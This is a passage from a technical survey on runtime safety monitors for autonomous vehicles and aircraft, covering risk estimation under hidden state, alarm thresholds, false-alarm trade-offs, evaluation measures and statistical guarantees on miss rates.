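The strict definition of the safe operating region calls for an alarm as soon as a shutdown is possible within the prediction horizon, whereas predictability concerns when a shutdown becomes inevitable. In the four-state example with a horizon of one event, both lead to an alarm at the high reading. With a horizon of two, the strict definition requires an alarm from the start, because the fan may have just stopped without any sign. A predictable event can therefore still arrive too soon for the fallback if it becomes certain only one event beforehand.

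### Estimating the hidden state and its risk

Very little is inevitable on roads and runways, so a monitor usually has to work with probabilities. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows how to calculate the risk when a model of the system is available. Its example is an aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception module reports whether the vehicle is on the right, in the middle or on the left, and it is sometimes wrong.

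The monitor starts with the vehicle on the right. In one version of the model, the vehicle then either stays there or moves to the middle, each with probability 1/2. The next report places it in the middle. The module gives that report with probability 3/4 if the vehicle really is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. By Bayes' rule,

P(middle | report) = (1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/3) = 9/13,

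or about 69%. The next report places the vehicle on the left, and the probability that it really is on the left rises to 99.9%.

The result after each report is a probability for every possible state, called a belief. The risk of a history τ is the average over these states, where r(s) is the risk in state s:

R(τ) = Σ P(s | τ) · r(s).

If the risk of a collision were 40% with the vehicle in the middle and 5% with it on the right, the risk after the second report would be 9/13 × 40% + 4/13 × 5%, or about 29%. That is the correct average over all approaches with the same two reports, but the risk on any single approach is either 40% or 5%, depending on where the vehicle is.

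Some of a system's probabilities are often unknown. For example, there may be no data on how often the driver of a maintenance vehicle waits. A Markov decision process can model such a system because some of its steps have known probabilities and others are open choices. Junges and colleagues define the risk as the highest value of R(τ) over all ways of making the open choices. In the runway example, the chance that the vehicle is still in the middle after the same three reports is 0.01% under one set of choices and 2.9% under another.

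The open choices make the calculation much harder. If a model has only probabilities, the monitor updates one belief after each observation, which is called filtering. If the model has only open choices, the monitor updates one set of possible states. If the model has both, the monitor has to keep a set of beliefs, which Junges and colleagues prove can grow exponentially. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor needs 2ⁿ beliefs after three observations. With n = 20, the model has 41 states and the monitor needs more than a million beliefs.

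Discarding any of the beliefs is unsafe because later observations can make the discarded belief the most dangerous one, and the monitor would then underestimate the risk. Rounding down small probabilities is also unsafe. In one small model, rounding a probability of 1/4 to zero made the next observation appear impossible.

The second algorithm takes only polynomial time. It works on the whole history at once:

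1. Make a copy of the model's states for each time step in the history.
2. From the last copy, add a step to "bad" with a probability equal to the risk of the state, and otherwise to "good".
3. Send every run that contradicts an observation back to the start, so that only runs that fit the history can finish.
4. Calculate the highest possible probability of ending in "bad", which is a linear programming problem.

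This method, called unrolling, needs more memory as the history grows, and it isn't always better than filtering in practice. Junges and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 histories per model and allowed one second for each answer. On the largest runway model, with 41,820 states, filtering failed before the 100th observation in every history. Unrolling with an exact solver reached the 100th observation in all 50 histories, but the 500th in only 11. On a model of a robot that has to recharge its battery, with 90,145 states, filtering reached the 500th observation in all 50 histories and unrolling in 46. Filtering did well there because few different beliefs were possible at any time.

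### When the model is learned as well

These calculations assume a correct model. Skurka and colleagues learn the model from simulated runs and store each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. The range starts wide and narrows as the system passes through the state more often. The monitor then calculates the highest risk that any values within the ranges allow, which also takes polynomial time.

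The ranges matter most for rare states. If a simulated robot has visited a state three times and never crashed afterwards, the simple estimate of the crash probability is zero, but a range would still include much higher values. On one model with two robots, a monitor that used simple estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the histories, though usually by a small amount. The monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error.

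The researchers also tested what happens when the learner lacks some of the variables that describe the system. Their proof that the monitor approaches the best possible one then no longer applies, because it requires the right set of states. The monitor still stayed cautious in most of these tests, but in a model of the game snakes and ladders it underestimated the risk of some histories. A range covers uncertainty about how often the system moves between known states, but it cannot account for a state that the model doesn't contain.

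With the same amount of data, the monitors with learned models were more accurate than two that learned the risk directly from observations. Part of this advantage comes from extra information, since the designers had to supply the states and the possible transitions between them, and the training runs had to include the true states. For a black box, a simulator may provide the true states, but somebody still has to know which variables matter. On one of the two largest models, a run did not finish within 12 hours, and on the other, every method gave results far from the best possible monitor's.

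Hidden state also affects safety proofs made before deployment. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, discuss an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Its proof of safety assumes that the obstacle detector's reported distance is within a fixed error of the true distance. A monitor can't check this assumption directly at runtime because the vehicle doesn't have the true distance, so the monitor can only estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest combining such probabilities into a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe, but their position paper describes a plan and has no test results.

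### Does it help to estimate the state first?

A monitor can predict a violation directly from its observations, or it can first estimate the hidden state and then predict from the estimate. Estimating the state cannot add information, because the estimate comes from the same observations, and it can lose information if the monitor keeps only a single best guess of the state.

Suppose an estimator assigns equal probability to a water tank holding 2 litres and holding 22. Its best guess is the average, 12 litres. If the probability that the tank won't run dry is 0.2 from 2 litres and almost 1 from 12 or 22, a monitor that uses the best guess reports a probability of almost 1. A monitor that weights both possibilities reports about 0.6.

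Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. Before deployment, they divide the system's states into small boxes and calculate a table of the lowest probability that the system stays safe for a fixed time, with one entry for each box and control command. At runtime, the monitor looks up every state to which the estimator gives a nonzero probability and averages the table entries, weighted by those probabilities.

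They prove that when the monitor reports a probability p of staying safe, the system stays safe in at least a fraction p of those cases. The proof needs three assumptions. The table must never overstate the safety of a state. The estimator must be well calibrated, so that a state to which it gives a probability of 30% is the true one 30% of the time. And given the true state, the monitor's report must carry no further information about what will happen.

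The test system had two simulated tanks that drained constantly and shared one water supply. The level sensors were noisy and sometimes wrongly reported a tank as empty or full. Calculating the table for 51,005 starting situations took about 24 hours on a large server. In 74 of 500 trials, a tank ran dry or overflowed. Cleaveland and colleagues compared three monitors by ranking score and calibration error. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor rates a random safe moment as safer than a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported probability and the actual share of safe outcomes.

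| What the monitor used | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess of the water levels | 0.828 | 0.016 |
| Probabilities of all possible levels | 0.867 | 0.003 |
| True water levels | 0.870 | 0.013 |

Using all the probabilities recovered nearly all of the score lost by using only the best guess. Surprisingly, the score was only 0.870 with the true levels. Some of the remaining errors occur because whether a tank overflows depends on future sensor errors, which even a complete view of the present would not reveal. The table is also deliberately pessimistic, so a better monitor might exceed 0.870.

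Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the probabilities did so well because they also indicate how accurate the estimator is about to be. The controller acts on the estimates, so inaccurate estimates are themselves a danger. If they are right, the monitor's output carries information beyond the true water levels, which violates the third assumption of the proof. The measured results were still good, but they would not follow from the theorem.

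*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) compares the two approaches for neural networks on six simulated systems. In the direct version, one network predicts from the recent observations whether an unsafe state will follow. In the two-step version, one network reconstructs the recent states and a second makes the prediction. The designers then train both together so that the second learns to cope with the first one's errors. The paper concludes that the two-step version works better overall, but the results depend on the test data. The table shows the share of correct predictions on five of the systems.

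| System | Separate samples, direct | Separate samples, two steps | Continuous runs, direct | Continuous runs, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 96.3% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Three water tanks | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Enzyme reactions | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Helicopter | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

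On separate samples, the two-step version did at least as well as the direct one on every system. On windows cut from continuous runs, which are closer to what a monitor receives in operation, the direct version did better on three of these systems and on the sixth, a model of a nerve cell (95.0% against 90.4%). The two-step version has an advantage in training because it learns from the true states as well as the outcomes, but that advantage mostly disappeared with continuous runs. Cairoli and colleagues point out that windows from the same run resemble each other, so the training data may cover the possible states poorly.

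A history of readings can replace a missing sensor when the hidden variable affects the visible ones in time. The helicopter monitor was right more than 99% of the time, although it received only noisy altitude readings and the model has 28 other variables. The danger was hitting the ground, and a few altitude readings in a row also show how fast the helicopter is descending. Its motion contained no randomness, so the present state fixed the future. The pendulum was harder because the monitor received only a noisy measure of its energy, and many combinations of angle and speed have the same energy. Ice is harder to detect in time because it often affects a car's motion only once the tyres begin to slip.

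### Can a monitor learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

A designer who cannot list every hidden hazard may hope for a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible in principle. In their setting, the test data may include classes that were absent from training. They use the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will with high probability come as close as desired to the best achievable error. The amount of data required must not depend on which of the permitted situations the algorithm faces.

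Fang and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. One obstacle is overlap. If smoke that was absent from training produces exactly the same grey picture as fog that was present, no detector can separate the two, and the limit of min(p, 1 − p) applies again. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. A picture missing from the training set may be a new example of something familiar or the first example of something unfamiliar. Designers cannot tell which from the training data unless they assume something about how the two differ.

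These theorems rule out a single detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input with no assumptions about what it will face, but they don't rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, and give theoretical support for some existing methods. The 2025 paper relaxes the data requirement by letting harder cases use more data than easy ones. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

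They also concern learning without examples of unfamiliar inputs. A monitor trained on simulated violations, like the first one for TaxiNet, has an advantage because it has examples of both violations and safe operation.

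## How are false alarms traded against misses?

On the cold road, 3% of the cars slide and no available signal shows which ones, so the monitor can at best report a risk. Someone then has to decide how high the risk must be before the monitor raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability of a violation within the prediction horizon, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Silence then has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. The alarm is cheaper if

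p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

In *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017) set the risk threshold for a collision warning by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Alarms at a risk just above that are still worth raising, even though about 999 in every 1,000 of them are false.

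The rule assumes that an alarm always prevents the violation. If the fallback succeeds in only a fraction e of cases, C_miss in the formula becomes e · C_miss. A fallback that works half the time therefore doubles the threshold to about 0.2%.

Motro and colleagues simulated pairs of cars that might collide, and estimated p very accurately by sampling 20,000 possible futures for each situation. The remaining errors come almost entirely from chance in the cars' later motion, so a better monitor with the same information could hardly avoid them. Each pair of numbers below gives the share of collisions missed, then the share of safe runs with a false alarm.

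| Situation and horizon | Runs with a collision | Miss costs the same | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, 1 s | 4.0% | 56.1% / 2.8% | 13.5% / 7.0% | 1.8% / 19.2% |
| Left turn, 2.5 s | 7.1% | 87.0% / 0.6% | 22.1% / 17.4% | 1.8% / 56.1% |
| Open space, 1 s | 34% | 25.2% / 10.2% | 2.1% / 44.1% | 0.1% / 66.3% |

Predicting further ahead causes more false alarms for the same miss rate. With the heaviest penalty on misses, both left-turn alarms miss 1.8% of collisions, but the one with the longer horizon has nearly three times the false-alarm rate. Ordinary traffic would give different rates, because the researchers chose situations in which the cars came close.

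A much faster alarm checked only the cars' expected positions. For the left turn with a one-second horizon, it was almost as good as the best alarm when misses and false alarms were weighted equally. When a miss counted as much as 100 false alarms, its average penalty per run was equivalent to about 2 false alarms, compared with 0.26 for the best alarm. At that weighting, the threshold for warning is a collision risk of about 1%, and in most situations with that risk the expected paths do not touch, so an alarm that extrapolates a single path for each car stays silent.

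Very low thresholds are also hard to apply accurately. Suppose a monitor simulates 1,000 futures and warns if at least 0.1% of them end in a collision, so a single collision triggers the alarm. If the true risk is 0.3%, the sample contains no collision about 5% of the time, and the monitor fails to warn. If the true risk is 0.03%, the sample contains at least one collision about 26% of the time, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

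Many classifiers produce scores that are not accurate probabilities. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which deals with alarms for processes heading towards an undesired outcome, works around this by trying different thresholds on past cases not used for training and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. For a vehicle, those cases would have to contain violations about as often as real driving does, or the chosen threshold would be too low. Designers who can't agree on the costs can instead fix an acceptable miss rate and look for a threshold that guarantees it.

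### Rare violations and frequent verdicts

A monitor that checks 10 windows a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe windows, it produces 36 false-alarm windows an hour. Violations may be 100 hours apart, in which case there are 3,600 false-alarm windows for each violation.

The share of alarms that are correct follows from Bayes' rule:

share correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

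where π is the share of windows that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe windows with an alarm, and f the share of safe windows with one. Suppose 10 unsafe windows precede each violation and the monitor detects them all. Then only 10 of 3,610 alarm windows are correct, or 0.28%. If the designers had tested the same monitor on simulated data in which 30% of the windows were unsafe, 99.8% of its alarms would have been correct. The monitor is no worse on the road, but violations are far rarer there.

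False-alarm rates also depend on whether one counts windows or alarm episodes. False-alarm windows tend to come in runs, because whatever triggers them usually lasts for more than a tenth of a second. If each run lasts 12 windows, the 36 windows make up 3 alarm episodes an hour. A 20-minute trip then has one false alarm on average, and if the episodes occur independently, about 63% of trips have at least one. If the 36 windows were instead spread out singly, the rate per window would be the same, but nearly every trip would have a false alarm.

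Whether the monitor is worth using can depend on how false alarms are counted. Suppose it prevents the one violation that would occur in 100 hours, and preventing that violation justifies up to 1,000 false alarms. Counting each false-alarm window separately gives 3,600 false alarms, which is too many, but counting each episode once gives 300, which is acceptable. Counting episodes makes more sense for a car that brakes once per episode, though a long interruption may be worse than a short one.

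Researchers often describe a monitor by its ROC curve, which plots the share of unsafe windows it detects against the share of safe windows in which it raises a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the same measure as the ranking score in the water-tank experiment, and a perfect score is 1.

A monitor can have an excellent ROC curve and still be useless, because nearly all of the area under the curve can come from thresholds that produce too many false alarms. If a monitor detects 99% of unsafe windows at a false-alarm rate of 1%, connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.99. But at ten windows a second, a 1% rate means 360 false-alarm windows an hour. If the designers can accept only one every 100 hours, they need a rate of 1 in 3.6 million, and at that point on the curve the monitor detects about 0.003% of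 unsafe windows.

The curve also leaves out the thresholds. In *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes*, Martin (2010) compared alarm rules whose curves looked similar but whose error rates at the same threshold differed considerably. He recommends examining the miss and false-alarm rates at each threshold as well as the curve.

### Waiting for more evidence

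A monitor can avoid some false alarms by not acting on a single suspicious window. Under a k-of-n rule, it raises an alarm only if at least k of the last n windows look suspicious. If each window looks suspicious with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm at a given moment is

Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i windows out of n.

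A 3-of-5 rule warns only when at least three of the last five windows look suspicious. If 1% of windows look suspicious in safe driving, and windows are independent, the chance of this at any step is about 1 in 100,000. At 10 steps a second, the rule is satisfied about once every three hours, whereas single windows look suspicious 360 times an hour. If 90% of unsafe windows look suspicious, the rule detects a lasting danger 99% of the time once all five windows are unsafe. The rule therefore reduces both false alarms and misses, but it delays the warning by at least two steps while the monitor waits for the third suspicious window. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in two steps.

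Assuming that windows are independent makes the 3-of-5 rule look better than it is, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. If all the false alarms came from shadows that each spoiled 10 windows in a row, there would be 36 shadows an hour, and the rule would still raise a false alarm for each one, but later.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, also takes into account how suspicious each reading is. It keeps a running total

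Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − a),

where x is the latest reading and a is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Normal readings pull the total back towards zero, and a series of moderately high ones pushes it up.

For TaxiNet's consistency monitor, x could be the gap in metres between the estimated and the calculated sideways movement. Suppose the gap is usually about 0.1 metres, the allowance is 0.3 and the limit is 1.0:

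| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap x (m) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The single large gap at step 2 does not cause an alarm, but the series of gaps that starts at step 5 causes one at step 7. A fixed limit on single readings could not give both results, because the harmless gap is larger than any in the dangerous series.

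If the average reading after a fault is m, the delay is roughly h/(m − a) steps. When the total starts at zero, a fault with an average gap of 0.6 metres takes 3 or 4 steps to detect, and one with an average gap of 0.4 metres takes about 10. A fault that stays below the allowance may never trigger an alarm. Raising h lengthens the delay proportionally, but if the readings are independent, it reduces the false alarm rate roughly exponentially. The test is therefore attractive for slow faults, but it offers little against a hazard that leaves no time for a second reading.

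If the designers know how readings are distributed in normal and in faulty operation, they can replace x − a with the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is under the fault than in normal operation. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, this amounts to setting the allowance halfway between their averages. For example, the allowance would be 0.3 if the gap averaged 0.1 in normal operation and 0.5 under the fault.

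### Optimal alarms for level crossings

Statisticians have studied the best possible alarm for a simpler problem, in which a randomly varying quantity, such as a river's height, an engine's temperature or an aircraft's offset, must not cross a fixed level. De Mare (1980), in *Optimal Prediction of Catastrophes with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, called an alarm system optimal if it detects catastrophes with a given high probability and raises as few false alarms as possible.

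The solution compares how probable the observations y are when a crossing C follows and when it doesn't. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that an alarm based on this ratio gives the fewest false alarms for a given detection rate. By Bayes' rule, setting a limit on the ratio is the same as raising an alarm when

P(C | y) ≥ P_b

for some fixed probability P_b. The cost rule has the same form. The only difference is that the designers choose P_b to reach a desired detection rate instead of calculating it from costs.

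For a Gaussian process, whose values follow bell curves, theorists can work out the best alarm explicitly. Lindgren (1985), in *Optimal Prediction of Level Crossings in Gaussian Processes and Sequences*, studied upward crossings at one future moment. The best alarm uses both the predicted value and the predicted slope, since a value just below the level is more likely to cross it when it is rising. Lindgren compared this with a naive alarm that uses only the predicted value and a fixed safety margin. In his example, the optimal alarm located crossings earlier and more precisely than the naive one, which tended to come late.

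Martin, a NASA researcher, considered a crossing at any step within the horizon, in either direction. The exact rule requires a slow calculation, so he also derived a simple approximation. If ŷⱼ is the predicted value j steps ahead and σⱼ the standard deviation of the prediction error, the monitor raises an alarm if for any j

|ŷⱼ| ≥ L + σⱼ · Φ⁻¹(P_b),

where L is the critical level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At P_b = 50% this number is 0, and the alarm comes only if the forecast itself reaches the level. At 0.1% it is −3.09. With TaxiNet's limit of 2.5 metres and a prediction error of 0.3 metres, the monitor would raise an alarm at a predicted offset of about 1.6 metres. With an error of 0.6 metres, it would do so at 0.65. Once the error exceeds 0.81 metres, the rule calls for an alarm even when the forecast puts the aircraft exactly on the centreline.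 A low threshold therefore limits how far ahead a monitor can usefully predict.

Martin tested the rules on a simulated process. Over all the levels and horizons he tried, the exact rule and its approximation had a larger area under the ROC curve than two common alternatives, which set a warning limit on either the current value or the value predicted for the end of the horizon. The approximation lost almost no accuracy except at low critical levels, and took 0.15 milliseconds per decision instead of 9.5. All the methods became less accurate as the horizon grew.

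In later work, Grage, Holst and colleagues (2010), in *Level crossing prediction with neural networks*, return to the rule based on value and slope, and Baxevani, Wilson and Scotto (2011), in *Prediction of Catastrophes in Space over Time*, generalise it to quantities that vary over an area. *React or Predict?* (2026) considers a sensor that sends its alarms over an unreliable wireless link, and measures the probability that the alarm arrives before the crossing. This measure is too lenient for a vehicle, where a late alarm counts as a miss.

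The theory lets designers calculate error rates without waiting for real failures, which helps when failures are rare. But these rates are only as accurate as the model of the process. For example, a long painted line that misleads TaxiNet makes the aircraft drift steadily to one side, while these models describe random variation.

### Three measures of a monitor's effect

Miss and false-alarm rates do not show what the errors do to the vehicle. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score what happens after each input, once for safety (S) and once for progress with the mission (M). They then compare the averages of these scores:

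- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with a perfect component − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The first two add up to the hazard without the monitor. The safety gain can be negative because a false alarm can cause harm.

A braking test in the CARLA driving simulator shows how much the choice of scores matters. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

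| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual frames and seldom interfered, but it prevented only half of the accidents, about 4 out of 8, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The simulation's braking rule was harsh. Once the car braked, it stayed stopped for the rest of the run, so a small error rate per frame became a large loss of driving time per trip. But the car also stopped instantly, so late alarms did less damage than they would on a road.

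In a test, a monitor for drones that must land in an emergency rejected 80% of the unsafe landing areas that the network proposed, but the average safety of the chosen spot improved by only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the monitor wrongly rejected a good spot, there was sometimes no other, and the drone came down by parachute wherever it was. A false alarm in that situation is a safety problem, and a rule for weighing false alarms against misses sets the threshold too low if it treats the false alarm as a mere inconvenience.

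The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also recommends judging a monitor as part of the system that uses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for driving.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare their three types of monitor on the network that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. They judged each picture separately and counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. Safety gain is then the share of all pictures that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

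The ODD monitor checked the approach cone, and the out-of-distribution monitor checked the same four picture statistics as the monitor on the DLR drone. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of values in the network's last internal layer during correct detections and rejected pictures that produced values outside those ranges.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not encountered in training. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of them.

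| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
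| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors cut the remaining hazard almost in half, to 10.5%, but wrongly rejected 31.1% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. They also consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems.

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures and lowered the hazard to 10.5%, not much better than the roughly 12.0% that rejecting as many at random would have achieved. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures they accepted. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly selective, since the network was wrong on 38% of the pictures it rejected. The share was 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution monitor, hardly more than the 20.2% in the whole set. The monitors'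 combined gain was close to the sum of their separate gains, but this is weak evidence that they complement each other, because monitors that rejected pictures at random would show the same pattern.

If accepting an error is more than about 5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a picture, then by the cost rule it would be better to reject every picture and land without the network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which was built to reject pictures from outside the cone even when the network gets them right. An error on a single picture is also much less serious than a failed landing, because another picture follows shortly afterwards.

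In a second experiment, the researchers damaged all the pictures in five ways and at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor because it cannot detect such damage. Each cell gives the results for small, medium and large damage, as percentages of all pictures.

| Damage | Hazard without a monitor | Out-of-distribution: residual hazard | Out-of-distribution: availability cost | Out-of-model-scope: residual hazard | Out-of-model-scope: availability cost |
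|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1, 45.1, 60.5 | 4.3, 0.5, 0.0 | 57.2, 53.7, 39.5 | 21.5, 32.3, 40.1 | 8.5, 9.0, 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 42.1, 61.6 | 17.3, 0.0, 0.0 | 26.7, 57.9, 38.4 | 19.2, 32.7, 48.6 | 8.2, 11.6, 15.4 |
| Fog | 24.2, 26.1, 29.3 | 15.3, 6.2, 1.2 | 31.1, 58.7, 66.6 | 19.2, 20.4, 21.3 | 7.6, 8.6, 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | 27.2, 38.6, 40.7 | 22.0, 32.7, 12.4 | 14.4, 13.4, 43.3 | 22.3, 32.6, 32.4 | 9.2, 10.8, 10.4 |
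| Gaussian noise | 31.9, 60.0, 81.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 67.9, 40.0, 18.4 | 28.0, 56.3, 76.9 | 11.4, 14.6, 8.5 |

The out-of-distribution monitor removed the hazard completely in 6 of the 15 cases, but only by rejecting at least 99.8% of the pictures. Rejecting nearly everything is sensible under the heaviest noise, where the network was wrong four times out of five. But the monitor also discarded practically all the pictures under the lightest noise, where the network was right on 68% of them. With small and medium frosted blur, the monitor did slightly worse than random rejection.

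The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective one on ordinary pictures, but it missed most of the errors on damaged ones, catching fewer than 6% under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal pictures first and using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest. They accept the high rejection rates because such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a broken camera, but less so for light fog, which a landing system might encounter often.

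### How people respond to false alarms

An automatic fallback responds to every alarm, however many earlier ones were false, but a person may not. The cost rule ignores this difference. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), volunteers worked on a task while alarms sounded, some of them false. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so if half were genuine, they responded to about half.

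A more sensitive monitor can make the system less safe if a human supervisor responds to the same share of alarms as are genuine. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of violations preceded by an alarm from 90% to 99%, but reduces the share of alarms that are genuine from 50% to 25%. A supervisor who can't tell which alarms are genuine would respond before 45% of violations at the old threshold and about 25% at the new one.

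Professionals who can see the situation for themselves may cope better with false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored genuine ones or reacted to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers can check a warning on their radar display. A pilot watching the centreline could check TaxiNet's alarms similarly, but a driver who has stopped watching the road has to decide whether to trust an alarm before knowing what caused it.

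## What can be guaranteed about how often a monitor misses?

Designers who set a maximum acceptable miss rate instead of weighing the consequences of errors need evidence that the monitor stays below that rate. Good results on the training runs are not enough, because the monitor may have overfitted to those runs.

### Testing the monitor on fresh runs

In conformance testing, the designers draw new scenes at random, simulate each one without acting on the alarms, and compare the monitor's output with what happened. A run counts as an error if it contains a miss or a false alarm.

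Let q be the monitor's true error rate and q̂ the rate measured in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For a difference of 1 percentage point and a confidence of 99.9%, the right-hand side must be at most 0.001. This requires n = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 38,000 runs. If the monitor then errs in 3% of them, the designers can be 99.9% confident that its true error rate is between 2% and 4%.

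The number is so high because the inequality has to cover every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance has the largest effect. A monitor that makes no errors at all in the test needs far fewer runs. If its true error rate were q, the probability of n runs without an error would be

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n runs first drops below 0.001 at n = 688, so 688 runs without an error establish a rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. If one error occurs, the designers need 920 runs in total for the same conclusion. The number of runs needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the target rate, and a rate below one in a million would take about 6.9 million runs without an error.

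These figures concern errors as a share of all runs, which can be misleading when violations are rare. If 1% of runs end in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 1% of runs. To limit the share of violations that the monitor misses, the designers must count only the runs that end in one. They then need 688 violations, all caught in time, which takes 68,800 runs if one run in 100 ends in a violation. A simulator can produce that many runs, but a real car with one violation every 100 hours would have to drive for 68,800 hours.

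The test runs must also be independent. Neighbouring windows from one run resemble each other, so 688 windows from seven runs are not 688 independent tests. Scenes must be sampled at random, because searching for violations changes how often each situation occurs. If the designers use the errors to retrain the monitor, they need new runs for the next test. Repeated testing also gives a bad monitor more chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 0.1% over ten rounds, each round's risk must be at most 0.01%, which raises the number of runs needed per round from 688 to 917.

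Even a perfect test measures a monitor's error rate for only one mix of situations. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by weighting each error by the operational profile, the probability of meeting each input in service. Suppose a monitor errs in 0.5% of daytime runs and 10% of night runs. Its error rate is just under 1% if one run in 20 is at night, and over 5% if half are.

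### Guarantees from the training runs alone

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning offers a guarantee without a separate test. It allows the monitor an error rate of up to ε, and the guarantee itself fails with a small probability δ, in case the training runs were unrepresentative. The bound has to hold for every monitor that the training program could have chosen, because the program picks the one that looks best on the training runs. If there are K possible monitors and the chosen one makes no errors in training, a sufficient number of runs is

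n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

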